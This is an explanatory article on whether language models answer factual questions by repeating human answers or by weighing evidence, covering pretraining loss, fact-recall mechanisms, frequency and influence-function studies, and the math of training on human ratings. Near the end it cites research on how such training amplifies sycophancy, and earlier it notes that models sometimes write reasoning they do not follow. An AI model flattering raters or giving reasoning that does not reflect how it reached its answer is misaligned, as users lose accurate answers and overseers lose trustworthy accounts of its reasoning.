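# Whether language models answer factual questions by repeating human answers or by weighing evidence

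## What is the difference between repeating a human answer and weighing the evidence?

A large language model is a program that learns to produce text from a very large body of writing, most of it by people. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and many people now use them as they once used an encyclopedia. The author of an encyclopedia entry either checked the facts or trusted someone who had, but it is less clear where a model's answers come from. In March 2024 the AI safety researcher Owain Evans gave an example in which GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model, was asked whether Fermat's Last Theorem is false and immediately answered "No". The theorem is that no positive whole numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is greater than 2, and the model's answer is correct. But Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof takes over a hundred pages of difficult mathematics, and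 Evans was confident that the model had not evaluated it before answering. The answer more likely came from the many texts that state that the theorem is true.

Whether a model repeats a human answer or weighs the evidence matters when people have the answer wrong or have never asked the question. It makes little difference for Fermat's theorem, because mathematicians have checked the proof.

### How a model produces an answer

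Models handle text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In a forward pass, the network runs the text so far, $c_t = (w_1, \dots, w_t)$, through its layers and computes a probability $P(w_{t+1} \mid c_t)$ for every token in the vocabulary. Software then picks a token from this distribution, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The number of layers is fixed, so each pass can perform only a limited number of sequential steps, however hard the question is.

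The network's weights, the numbers that determine these probabilities, are set by training. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Developers then train it further, commonly by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people rate the model's outputs, and training shifts the model towards answers that get higher ratings from these people or from a model of their ratings. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, put the number of raters in the tens of thousands.

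A model can also write out its reasoning before it answers, which researchers call chain of thought (CoT). Each token it writes becomes part of the input to the next forward pass, so a long derivation can spread over thousands of passes. The model answered "No" about Fermat immediately, without a chain of thought ("no-CoT" in the papers).

### What "repeating" covers

People usually call what happened in the Fermat case retrieval. Here, that means the model produces an answer stored in its weights because training text stated it, not that it searches the web. But people use the word for processes that differ considerably.

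The crudest way for a model to repeat a human answer is to copy it from one particular text. Evans thinks this is the wrong picture of a model trained for truthfulness. He suspects that such a model combines many human answers and gives more weight to those that resemble reliable sources (one simplified version treats the answer as a weighted majority vote of the training documents). He compares this with averaged forecasts, prediction markets and PageRank, the algorithm that ranks web pages by the links pointing to them. All of these take human judgments as input and can do better than most of the people who supplied them, but they also fail if nearly everyone errs in the same direction.

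Recalling a stored fact is different again, because the fact may not itself answer the question. *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs* (Evans, 2026), a primer on reasoning that models do without writing it down, gives the example of asking who won the Nobel Prize for literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. The answer is Camilo José Cela. Probably no training text links the two people, so a model that answers correctly right away has presumably recalled two facts and combined them. So a model's use of recall does little to settle whether it repeated a human answer. It did if it recalled the verdict itself, but if it recalled observations and derived a verdict from them, it was already doing something with evidence.

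### A counterfactual definition of weighing

A human answer is a statement of the answer in text written by people. First-order evidence is the observations, proofs and arguments that bear on whether the claim is true. The two usually agree, because the people who wrote the answers had looked at the evidence or had read someone who did. So a correct answer from a model doesn't show whether the model repeated human answers or weighed the evidence. To tell which it did, we have to ask what it would answer if the evidence pointed to a different answer from the one people had written.

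Let $E$ be the first-order evidence that reaches the model, through its training text or through the prompt, and $H$ the human answers in its training text. The model's answer is then some function $A(E, H)$. The model weighs evidence on a question if a relevant change in the evidence, with the human answers as they were, would change its answer:

$$A(E', H) \neq A(E, H)$$

If only changes in $H$ make a difference, the model is repeating.

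If the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in the training text had contained a fatal error that nobody had noticed, and every reference work had still called the theorem proved, GPT-3.5-turbo's immediate answer would almost certainly still have been "No". Another of Evans's examples is the question whether President Eisenhower was born before George Orwell. If no text compares the two men, but the training text gives their birth years, 1890 and 1903, and different years there would have reversed the model's answer, then the model weighs evidence on this question, even though the evidence is simple.

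What counts as evidence depends on the question. In the second example, Eisenhower's birth year is evidence about who came first, but it is a human answer to the question of when Eisenhower was born. We therefore can't say whether a model weighs evidence without specifying the question. The definition also allows mixtures, in which an answer depends partly on $E$ and partly on $H$. It doesn't require a model to weigh evidence well, so a model that weighs evidence badly can do worse than one that repeats human answers.

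### Evans's claim, and three ways it could fail

Evans argues that a model's immediate answer to a factual question usually comes from human answers, in Wikipedia and similar sources, that pretraining and RLHF have given extra weight. The model may well be able to supply a proof or cite studies if a user asks afterwards, but that later text cannot have caused the earlier answer. If the model writes out its reasoning first, Evans thinks the reasoning is much more likely to determine the answer, though he acknowledges that models sometimes write reasoning they do not follow.

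He proposed this in an essay in dialogue form, with no new experiments, and marked parts of it as speculation. He had in mind GPT-4 and Claude 3, which are several generations older than the models of late 2026. His thesis is best read as an informed conjecture about what models usually do, and he listed three ways in which an immediate answer could rest on evidence.

Trained intuition lets human experts judge new claims in their field better than chance without spelling out why. They acquire it through long practice of slow, explicit reasoning. Evans sees a parallel in distillation, which means training a fast process on the outputs of a slower and better one. A model could write out its evaluations of many claims and then be trained on the results. He expected such intuitions to become more useful within a few years, but he did not expect them to make the models of 2024 reliably truthful.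 His reason was that even the best experts lack reliable instant intuitions in some domains, which is why people developed controlled experiments and mathematical proof.

A model could also reason inside the forward pass by combining stored facts, as in the question about Eisenhower and Orwell. Evans reported that GPT-4 had trouble with such questions when the two birth years were close together, and he thought the ability was real but limited.

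The last possibility is inference during training. Suppose several facts in the training text together imply an answer that no text states. The network might derive that answer while learning to store the facts compactly. Evans doubted that this happens for complex scientific questions. Models trained on statements of the form "A is B" did not automatically learn that B is A, even though this is one of the simplest inferences.

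In the 2026 primer, Evans again says that unwritten reasoning could happen in the forward pass or during training. He also concedes that researchers are often unsure whether a model has reasoned or memorised the response.

### Rival descriptions

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) described a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to how those forms tend to combine, without reference to meaning. They argue that language pairs form with meaning and that the training data contain only form. If so, a model cannot weigh evidence, because it has no access to what the evidence is about.

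Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) develop a related view in more mechanical detail in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*. They describe text generation as a random walk over tokens and conclude that nothing inside the process separates a true continuation from a false one. They call the result "Epistemia", in which plausible wording replaces evaluation and the reader feels informed. Their warning to readers is fair, but their conclusion about the mechanism does not follow from the random-walk description. Every model draws its next token from some distribution $P(w_{t+1} \mid c_t)$, so the description fits a network that computes this distribution by carefully weighing evidence as well as one that does not. *Beyond Epistemia* (2026) objects instead to their treatment of human judgment and text generation as two pipelines with matching stages, on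 the grounds that this layout can show how the stages differ but leaves no way to ask whether they correspond at all.

In *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI*, Tayyar Madabushi, Torgbi and Bonial (2025) take a middle position, arguing that models extrapolate from patterns in their training data and that the prompt directs them to the relevant patterns. As evidence that models are not stochastic parrots, they give the prompt "1 + 3 = 5; 7 + 12 = 20; 8 + 3 =". A model completes this with 12, though the token most likely to follow "8 + 3 =" on its own is surely 11. The example refutes less than they claim, since a parrot that took the whole prompt into account might also answer 12. But it is a small case of weighing under the counterfactual definition, because the model follows the unusual rule suggested by the worked sums instead of giving the 11 found in human texts, and different sums would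 have produced a different answer.

Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues cite tests of planning with stacks of coloured blocks as evidence against any strong reading of that result. GPT-4 solved 35.6% of the problems at best, and between 0 and 2% when the experimenters replaced the familiar words with unrelated ones. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so the figures are old, but the test is well designed because it removes the problems' resemblance to training text without changing their logic.

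Farrell and colleagues compare large models with libraries, markets and bureaucracies. A market price compresses what thousands of buyers and sellers know into one usable number, and a model does something similar for text. This resembles Evans's idea of aggregation. Farrell and colleagues add that such systems have no conception of truth and falsity, whereas people revise their picture of the world as evidence comes in. If this claim covers every answer a model gives, it rules out in advance the exceptions that Evans left open.

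### Is testimony not evidence too?

One objection to this contrast is that human answers are testimony, and testimony is evidence, so a model that relies on what people wrote is weighing legitimate evidence. People also rely on testimony. For example, many can state Fermat's Last Theorem, though very few have worked through the proof. Gelfert (2018), in *Testimony*, reports that most philosophers accept testimony as an important source of knowledge, perhaps the only one that could give us anything like the range of knowledge we think we have.

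In the classic treatment, *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig begins by listing things he believes without having the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer. He argues that a layperson B can have good reason to believe a proposition $p$ because B has good reason to think that an expert A has good reason to believe it. But B's reason is not evidence for $p$, because the case for $p$ gets no stronger when B learns that A has evidence. A chain of people who each rely on the next is unsound unless it ends with someone who has the evidence.

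Almassi (2007), in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, finds Hardwig's arguments inconclusive at best and holds that B's good reason to trust A is evidence for $p$. That seems right in the ordinary sense of "evidence". If a competent doctor tells a patient that a lump is benign, the patient has some evidence that it is benign.

Repeating a human answer differs from weighing first-order evidence even if testimony counts as evidence, which is why the definition specifies "first-order". As Hardwig saw, whatever one calls B's reasons, they logically depend on A's. If A is wrong, B is wrong too, and nothing B knows would reveal the mistake. The same is true of a model that repeats human answers. For much of the twentieth century, medical textbooks attributed stomach ulcers to stress and excess acid, although pathologists had occasionally reported bacteria in stomach tissue. In the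 1980s, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren showed that a bacterium causes most ulcers. A model trained only on text from before 1980 would answer "stress and acid" if it repeated human answers, no matter how many doctors' answers it combined, because they all learned it from the same textbooks. If it weighed the evidence, the scattered reports of bacteria could at least make its answer less certain.

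A person can also combine testimony with weighing evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes a view on which people may believe what others tell them without checking, provided they stay alert to signs that the report is false. Such a person starts with a human answer but would drop it if they observed something that contradicted it. A model could conceivably work this way, and its answer would then rest partly on evidence under the counterfactual definition.

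Repeating human answers can still be reasonable. Hardwig thought that a person who insisted on judging everything independently would end up with crude, untested and therefore irrational beliefs. For most factual questions, a model that repeats well will be more accurate than one that reasons poorly. Evans suggests that models recall far more facts than any one person does, so a larger share of their assertions is unchecked, and that they may be less able than people to identify what their assertions are based on.

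### Understanding a claim and knowing what justifies it

A model that repeats an answer may still understand it. For example, a model can explain that $3^2 + 4^2 = 5^2$ is not a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem, because the theorem concerns exponents above 2. The model needs some understanding of what the theorem states to explain this, but it doesn't need to understand why the theorem is true.

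Hila (2025), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, distinguishes two kinds of justification. A belief can be justified because it comes from a reliable source, or because the believer can see the grounds for it. Hila argues that models provide only the first kind, passing on information whose grounds other people have already established. This seems to fit the Fermat answer. But Hila offers a philosophical argument, not experimental evidence, that it holds for everything models produce, and a model that works through a problem in writing before answering may provide the second kind.

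A user can't tell whether a model repeated an answer or weighed the evidence by asking for its reasons. If asked to justify its "No" to a question about Fermat's Last Theorem, a model will probably give a fair outline of Wiles's proof, including the roles of elliptic curves and modular forms. But it may be repeating that outline too, because people have published similar ones, including on Wikipedia.

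## How does pretraining turn human answers into a model's answers?

In pretraining, a model only learns to predict the next token. Where the training text contains a question, the next tokens are usually an answer somebody wrote, and nothing in pretraining checks whether that answer is true.

### Why a model matches the answers in its text

For each token, training computes a loss, $-\log P(w_{t+1} \mid c_t)$. The loss is zero if the model gave the actual next token a probability of 1, and it grows as that probability shrinks. Training lowers the average loss over the whole text.

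Suppose a context $c$ occurs $N$ times in the training text and the answer $a$ follows it $n_a$ times, so that $a$ has the share $p_a = n_a/N$. If each answer is a single token, the average loss on this context is

$$L = -\sum_a p_a \log P(a \mid c) = -\sum_a p_a \log p_a + \sum_a p_a \log \frac{p_a}{P(a \mid c)}$$

The first sum on the right depends only on the text, so training can't change it. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. It is never negative, and it is zero only if $P(a \mid c) = p_a$ for every answer. The loss is therefore lowest when the model gives each answer a probability equal to its share in the text.

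For example, suppose 90 of 100 texts complete "The capital of Australia is" with "Canberra" and 10 with "Sydney". A model that gives Canberra 90% and Sydney 10% has an average loss of 0.33 (with natural logarithms). A model that gives Canberra 99% and Sydney 1% is closer to the truth, but its loss is 0.47, so training would push it back towards 90%.

Few long contexts occur more than once in the training text, so the network has to treat similar contexts alike. It therefore learns roughly the probability of an answer in text of that kind. The same question can have one distribution of answers in textbooks and another in joke forums, and a prompt that reads like a textbook will tend to get the textbook's answer. The answer also depends on how the software picks each token. If it always picks the most probable one, it will answer "Canberra" every time, but if it samples from the distribution,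 it will answer "Sydney" about one time in ten.

The derivation shows which probabilities fit the text best, but not whether the network stores answers or works them out. The two methods could give different results on a question that the text doesn't contain. The derivation also doesn't show whether a network learns correct answers more easily than equally frequent wrong ones.

### The voting picture

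Evans gives a simplified model of how this might produce an answer, based on a suggestion by the researcher Andrew Trask. Suppose the model has memorised every training document. When someone asks a question $Q$, each document $d$ that states an answer gets a vote, with a weight $w(Q,d)$ that depends on how similar the document is to the question. In symbols,

$$P(a \mid Q) = \frac{\sum_{d \text{ states } a} w(Q,d)}{\sum_{d} w(Q,d)}$$

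where documents that state no answer have a weight of zero.

If six documents state answer A, three state answer B and all have the same weight, A gets $6/9$, or 67%. If each of the three documents for B is three times as relevant to the question, B gets $9/15$, or 60%, even though fewer documents support it. Training on human ratings could further shift the weights towards documents that resemble reliable sources. Evans adds that the similarity has to come from a simpler language model, because the account would explain nothing if its weights $w$ came from the model it is meant to explain.

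DeepMind's model RETRO works somewhat like this. It searches a large database for the documents most similar to the input and uses them to predict the next token. According to Evans, it predicted text about as well as GPT-3 despite having 25 times fewer parameters, but he knew of no ambitious follow-up.

If a model's answer were exactly a vote among the documents it was trained on, the model would never weigh evidence in an immediate answer, because only documents that state an answer would count. A pathologist's report from 1940 that mentions bacteria in a stomach sample doesn't state what causes ulcers, so it wouldn't count against the textbooks that give stress as the cause.

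### When a vote beats the voters

A vote can be much more accurate than the individual voters. Condorcet showed this in the eighteenth century for independent voters who are each right more than half the time. If each is right 60% of the time, a majority of 11 voters is right about 75% of the time and a majority of 101 voters about 98% of the time. The most common answer can be right even when most documents are wrong, if their errors are scattered. For example, if 40% of documents give the right answer and the other 60% are spread evenly over six wrong answers, each wrong answer gets only 10%.

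But documents are not independent, since people copy from each other and learn from the same teachers. If the errors of any two documents have a correlation of $\rho$, the average of $n$ documents is only as reliable as the average of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With $\rho = 0.2$, a thousand documents are worth about five, and no number of further documents would raise this above five. When most people share the same misconception, more text makes the vote more confident without making it more accurate.

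Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Evans tested for this failure in 2021 with TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. The best model they tested, a version of GPT-3, answered 58% of the questions truthfully, while people answered 94% truthfully. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones. One would expect this if larger models match their training text more closely and that text repeats the misconceptions.

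TruthfulQA is now mainly of historical interest. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (He, He and colleagues, 2025) still cites it as evidence that models struggle with conspiracy-style prompts, but the TruthfulQA scores are from models with little training for truthfulness. The questions and many texts correcting the misconceptions have also been public for five years. A current model could get a high score by repeating the corrections, so a high score would no longer show much about whether it weighs evidence.

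### Why the picture is inaccurate

Evans himself calls the voting picture inaccurate. It rules out all three ways he thinks an immediate answer could rest on evidence, and models do some reasoning without writing it down. For example, they can answer elementary maths questions that don't appear in their training text, which a vote can't do because it can only return an answer that some document states.

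The assumption that the model has memorised every document is also unrealistic. One of the models in *NanoKnow* (Gu, Jedidi and Lin, 2026) has about 1.9 billion parameters, which take up roughly 4 gigabytes at two bytes each, while its training corpus is about 171 gigabytes. The network can't store all the documents and count them when a question comes in. Any tallying must happen mostly during training, through thousands of small changes to the same weights.

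### How a transformer recalls a fact

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which keep a vector (a list of numbers) for each token of the input. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from one token's vector to another's, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that processes each vector separately. The heads and the MLP add their outputs to the existing vectors. After the last layer, the model compares the final token's vector with a stored vector for each token in the vocabulary and assigns higher probabilities to tokens that match better.

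Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, described how this machinery completes a sentence such as "LGA 775 is created by". (LGA 775 is a processor socket made by Intel.)

1. In the early layers, the model builds up the vector of the subject's last token, here the end of "LGA 775", until it contains many attributes of the subject. It does this whether or not the prompt asks about them.
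2. Information about the relation, "is created by", moves to the final token of the prompt.
3. In later layers, attention heads at the final token extract an attribute from the subject's vector, and the model outputs "Intel".

*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes the first step in more detail, drawing on a study of athletes' names. Attention heads in the first layers combine the parts of a name at its last token. The MLPs that follow turn the combined name into a representation of the athlete's sport, which later heads can easily extract.

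The account suggests that the model looks up the right attribute by using the relation as a query. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) argues that the main mechanism is addition instead. Some heads extract attributes of the subject regardless of the relation, other heads promote answers that fit the relation regardless of the subject, and a mixed group depends on both. Apart from a rescaling step, the final vector is a sum of the outputs $o_k$ of all these components, so the score of an answer $a$ with the stored vector $u_a$ is a sum as well:

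$$\text{score}(a) = u_a \cdot \sum_k o_k = \sum_k u_a \cdot o_k$$

*InversionView* (2024) supports this with the Intel example. Some heads promote "chip", "hardware" and "Intel", which fit the subject, and others promote "Apple", "Nintendo" and "Intel", which fit the relation. Suppose the first group adds 3 to the scores of "chip" and "Intel", and the second adds 2 to the scores of "Apple", "Nintendo" and "Intel". Neither group raises "Intel" above the other words it promotes, but the combined scores are 5 for "Intel", 3 for "chip" and 2 each for "Apple" and "Nintendo". Converting these scores to probabilities among the four words gives "Intel" about 81%.

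This would explain why models often name a plausible but wrong company when the subject is obscure. The first group contributes little in these cases, while the second still promotes well-known companies.

Where the facts are stored seems to vary between models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms that MLPs in early layers play a key role in GPT-based models, but finds that in models based on Alibaba's Qwen, the associations are concentrated more in the attention modules. Both arrangements are possible in theory. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) constructs one transformer that selects the requested attribute with an MLP and another that does so with attention heads alone. In the first, the length of the vectors grows only with the logarithm of the number of subjects, so a fairly short vector can hold the answers for very many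 subjects. These constructions prove that such networks can exist, but trained models may work in less orderly ways.

None of the steps above evaluates evidence that LGA 775 comes from Intel. The weights link the name to the company, presumably because the training text did. But researchers have worked out this mechanism on short prompts about a single relation, where there is hardly any evidence to evaluate. Their findings therefore show that retrieval happens and roughly how it works, but not how much of a model's answering consists of it.

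### How accuracy depends on frequency

If models store answers because training text states them, they should answer questions about frequently stated facts more accurately than questions about rare ones. Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues reported in 2022 that models answer a question correctly more often if the entities in the question and the answer appear together in more pretraining documents. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2023) introduced PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions about people, places and works of widely varying popularity, measured by Wikipedia page views. Larger models did better mainly on questions about popular subjects. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, answered 16% correctly, and the much larger GPT-3 davinci-003 answered only 19% correctly.

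These models are very old, but newer studies have found the same pattern with better data. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Wikipedia and recorded every mention of each entity, including indirect ones such as "the team". This let them pick out the PopQA questions whose subject and answer often occur together, and compare their models with others of similar size.

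| Model | All PopQA questions | Questions whose subject and answer often occur together |
|---|---|---|
| LMEnt, up to 1 billion parameters | 7.4% | 66% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 8.7% | 67% |
| OLMo-1B | 10.4% | 66% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 13.9% | 74% |
| SmolLM-1.7B | 14.9% | 73% |

The LMEnt models trained on at most 4.7% as many tokens as the others, but they matched Pythia and the first OLMo on frequent facts and trailed the two best models mostly on rare ones. Gottesman and colleagues also found that models learn a fact better when the text names the entities explicitly.

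Gu and colleagues searched the training corpus of nanochat, a family of small models, for the answers to standard quiz questions. The corpus is fully public and contains 97 million web documents. For each question, they retrieved the 100 best-matching documents, kept those that contained the answer as a string, and had another language model discard coincidental matches. All but the smallest models were more than twice as accurate on questions with more than 50 supporting documents as on questions with 1 to 5. The smallest models, with 561 million parameters, answered fewer than 1% of the supported questions correctly by exact match, so there was little accuracy to compare.

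The difference between some support and none was even larger. One model with 1.9 billion parameters correctly answered 19.6% of Google users' questions when the search had found a supporting document, and 0.8% when it had not. The questions without support may be harder for other reasons, such as being about more obscure things. Still, a model that often derived answers from other information would presumably have got more than 0.8% of them right.

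Frequency studies can't easily distinguish repeating from weighing evidence, because when many documents state a fact, many probably also contain evidence for it, so $H$ and $E$ grow together. He and colleagues came closer to separating them by asking about the same fact in two directions. In their example, a model may agree that Diego Maradona has a sibling named Raul Maradona, but not that Raul Maradona has a sibling named Diego Maradona. The two statements are logically equivalent, so any evidence for one is equally evidence for the other.

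He and colleagues counted names in Dolma, an 11-terabyte public training corpus, and tested OLMo2-32B on true statements about marriages, siblings, twin towns and borders. For couples in which one spouse was mentioned at least 100,000 times in the corpus and the other at most 1,000 times, the model recognised 70.9% of the marriages when the question named the more famous spouse first and 45.0% when the order was reversed. The difference disappeared when both spouses were mentioned often. All the statements in this test were true, so the model may simply have been more likely to answer yes when a famous name came first. Either way, its answers depended on the order of the names, which has no bearing on whether two people are married.

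Nobody outside the companies can do such counts for the models most people use, because developers rarely disclose their training text. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tested 32 open and proprietary models on 1,094 questions about little-known matters on which sources may disagree. It had to use a public corpus as a stand-in for the training text, so its findings on exposure are associations. Larger models answer more questions about rare facts correctly than the models of 2022 did, but rare facts remain a problem in principle because most knowledge appears only infrequently in web text (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, 2026).

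### Influence functions

Counting shows which facts a model tends to know. To find out which documents led to a particular answer, researchers can use influence functions, which estimate how the answer would change if a document were removed and the model retrained. Measuring this directly would take a complete training run for every document.

Let $\theta^*$ be the trained weights, which minimise the average loss over $N$ documents. Now give one document $x$ a little extra weight $\epsilon$:

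$$\theta^*(\epsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(x_i, \theta) + \epsilon L(x, \theta)$$

At the minimum, the gradient of this expression is zero. Differentiating that condition with respect to $\epsilon$ gives $\frac{d\theta^*}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1} \nabla_\theta L(x, \theta^*)$ at $\epsilon = 0$, where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. If $f$ is the quantity of interest, such as the log-probability of the model's answer, the chain rule gives the influence of $x$ on $f$:

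$$I_f(x) = -\nabla_\theta f(\theta^*)^\top H^{-1} \nabla_\theta L(x, \theta^*)$$

The influence is large if learning $x$ and raising the probability of the answer would change the weights in similar directions. $H^{-1}$ corrects for some directions being much easier to move in than others.

The simplest case is a model with one weight that learns the average of some numbers, with the loss $(\theta - x)^2/2$. For the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, the trained weight is 4 and $H$ is 1, so the influence of the 10 on the weight is 6. Removing the 10 corresponds to $\epsilon = -1/5$, so the predicted new average is $4 - 6/5 = 2.8$, compared with a true average of 2.5.

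For language models the approximation is much rougher. The formula assumes that training has reached a true minimum, which it rarely does. $H$ is also far too large to compute, since it has as many rows and columns as the model has parameters. In 2023, Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic used an approximation of $H$ called EK-FAC to make the calculation feasible for models with up to 50 billion parameters. They found that as models got larger, the influential documents shared less of the output's wording and were related to it more abstractly.

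### Tracing facts and arithmetic to documents

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used this method to compare factual questions with reasoning questions. They studied two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and gave each model 40 questions of each kind. A typical factual question was which mountain is the world's tallest and how tall it is. They chose the factual questions so that each model got half of them right. The reasoning questions involved two-step arithmetic, finding the slope of a line, and solving linear equations, and the models had to write out their reasoning step by step. They gave each model only the types of reasoning question that it got right at least 80% of the time.

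Ruis and colleagues then ranked 5 million pretraining documents, about 2.5 billion tokens, by their influence on each completion. For the 7B model, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of factual questions. For the 35B model, this was 30%, perhaps because its questions were more obscure (such as when the Beinecke Library opened). Answers to reasoning questions appeared in the top 500 only twice for the 7B model and never for the 35B model.

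The documents that influenced the reasoning were often about the method. For the 20 slope questions, a document that showed how to calculate a slope, in code or mathematics, was among the top 100 for 16 questions with the 7B model and for all 20 with the 35B model. A document that strongly influenced one slope question usually had a strong influence on the others too, although the questions used different numbers. Factual questions mostly showed no such correlation. Relative to the amount of information in the completion, individual documents also had less influence on the reasoning than on the factual answers. Wikipedia and trivia sites were prominent sources for facts, while code and mathematics were prominent sources for reasoning.

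Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models solve such problems by applying procedures learned from many documents, rather than by retrieving solutions. The correlations support this well, particularly because they were mostly absent for control questions that looked similar but needed no reasoning. The absence of answers from the top 500 documents is weaker evidence than it seems, because influential documents could hardly state full answers if almost no documents did. When they searched a subset of the 5 million documents for answers to the 20 arithmetic questions, they found answers to individual steps for 13 questions but a full answer for only one. Their sample is also only a fraction of the pretraining text, which may be why 45% of the factual answers were missing from the 7B model's top documents.

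The models answered the factual questions at once and the mathematical ones with written steps, and no question was answered both ways. The result therefore does not establish that models repeat when they answer at once and reason when they write out steps. Arithmetic might depend on documents about procedures even when answered at once, and the answer to a factual question might depend on the same Wikipedia article with or without a chain of thought.

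The factual questions also gave a model little evidence to weigh. A model can't work out from general principles when the Beinecke Library opened, so it can only get the date from text that states it. A question such as what causes ulcers would test Evans's claim better, because the training text contains both stated answers and evidence. Researchers could then test whether clinical observations influence the model's answer independently of the texts that state it.

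### What happens when researchers remove the documents

Influence scores are estimates. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) checked them by retraining. They trained GPT-2-type models on Wikipedia and looked at the ten most influential sentences for each of a set of facts, such as that Paris is the capital of France. Only 19% of these sentences mentioned both entities in the fact, and 66% mentioned just one. Some were fragments like "Buenos Aires, October 23." The models were tiny by current standards, and influence seems to become more meaningful with scale, but the result still suggests that Ruis and colleagues' percentages are a poor measure of how many factual answers came from documents that state them.

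Sindlinger and colleagues also trained the model again without the sentences that mentioned both entities of a fact, and without most sentences that mentioned a less common entity at all. Accuracy on 3,221 facts fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%. This drop understates the effect of removing the sentences, because the second model got some facts right that the first had got wrong. The first model got about 660 facts right, and the second got 261 of these (roughly 40%) wrong. It still got the rest right, even though the sentences that mentioned both entities had been removed.

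In a larger experiment, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, went back to early stages in the training of the 1- and 7-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2. They picked facts that the model had learned during a particular stretch of training, and repeated that stretch with some documents replaced by unrelated ones. When they replaced the documents that mentioned both the subject and the answer, the model learned fewer of these facts, while its accuracy on other facts hardly changed. But its accuracy on the chosen facts stayed 30.7 to 66.5 percentage points above a baseline that always guesses the most common answer. The model stopped learning them only when the researchers replaced every document that mentioned the subject or the answer, which was between 17% and 44% of the text.

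The model may have learned some of these facts in earlier training, which Nadkarni and colleagues did not change. It may also have linked the two entities through a third that appeared with each of them in different documents. In that case, the model would have combined facts to produce an answer that no single document stated.

Some of the facts that survived in Sindlinger and colleagues' experiment may have a simpler explanation. Their filter missed some variants of names, and the test was multiple choice, so a model could do fairly well by preferring common answers. It could also use related information, such as a Polish surname, which makes Warsaw a more likely birthplace than Lima even for someone the model has never read about. That answer would be a guess, but it would rest on evidence and would change if the surname were Peruvian.

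## What does training on human ratings add?

After pretraining, a model assigns some probability to every common answer to a question, including the popular wrong ones. RLHF changes these probabilities by rewarding answers that people rate highly. Its effect on factual answers depends on how the raters decide which answer is right.

### From ratings to a reward

A rater typically sees a question with two answers and picks the better one. Suppose a user asks whether people use only 10% of their brains, and one answer is yes and the other no. A careful rater will look the question up, a hurried one will rely on what they already believe, and hardly any will read studies of brain activity. So the rater's verdict is usually a human answer too, taken from a reference work or from memory.

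People can't rate every answer a model produces during training, so developers fit a reward model to a sample of ratings. This second network gives each answer $y$ to a question $x$ a score $r(x,y)$. In the widely used Bradley–Terry model, the difference between two scores determines the probability that a rater prefers the first answer:

$$P(y \succ y') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))}}$$

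If 88% of raters prefer one answer to another, the preferred answer will score about 2 higher whether it is correct or a misconception, because the truth affects the scores only through the raters' choices.

### How the reward changes an answer

Training then moves the model towards answers with high scores, with a penalty for moving far from where it started. If $\pi_0(y \mid x)$ is the probability of an answer before this training and $\pi(y \mid x)$ the probability after it, the aim is to maximise

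$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x,y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new probabilities and the old ones, and a larger $\beta$ makes the penalty heavier. To find the maximum, define

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ scales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. With this definition, the quantity to maximise equals $\beta \log Z(x)$ minus $\beta$ times the divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$. Only the divergence depends on $\pi$, and it reaches its minimum of zero when $\pi = \pi^*$. So the trained probability of an answer is proportional to its original probability times $e^{r/\beta}$.

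Suppose a pretrained model answers a question correctly 40% of the time and gives a common misconception 60% of the time. With $\beta = 1$ and a reward gap of 2 in favour of the correct answer, training raises the odds of a correct answer from $0.4/0.6$ to $0.4e^2/0.6 \approx 4.9$, a probability of about 83%. If the raters share the misconception, the gap is $-2$ and training lowers the probability of a correct answer to about 8%. Training rewards answers that raters accept, so it favours correct answers only to the extent that raters do.

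A small $\beta$ exaggerates the raters' preferences. If 55% of raters prefer an answer, the reward gap is 0.2, but with $\beta = 0.1$ this has the same effect as an 88% preference with $\beta = 1$.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use the same formula to show that the change also depends on how certain the model was before training. A model that gave the correct answer 99.9% of the time would still give it 99.3% of the time after training with the mistaken raters in the example. An answer that started at 0.01% would rise only to 0.07% with a gap of 2 in its favour. With moderate rewards, RLHF mostly shifts probability among answers that pretraining has already made likely.

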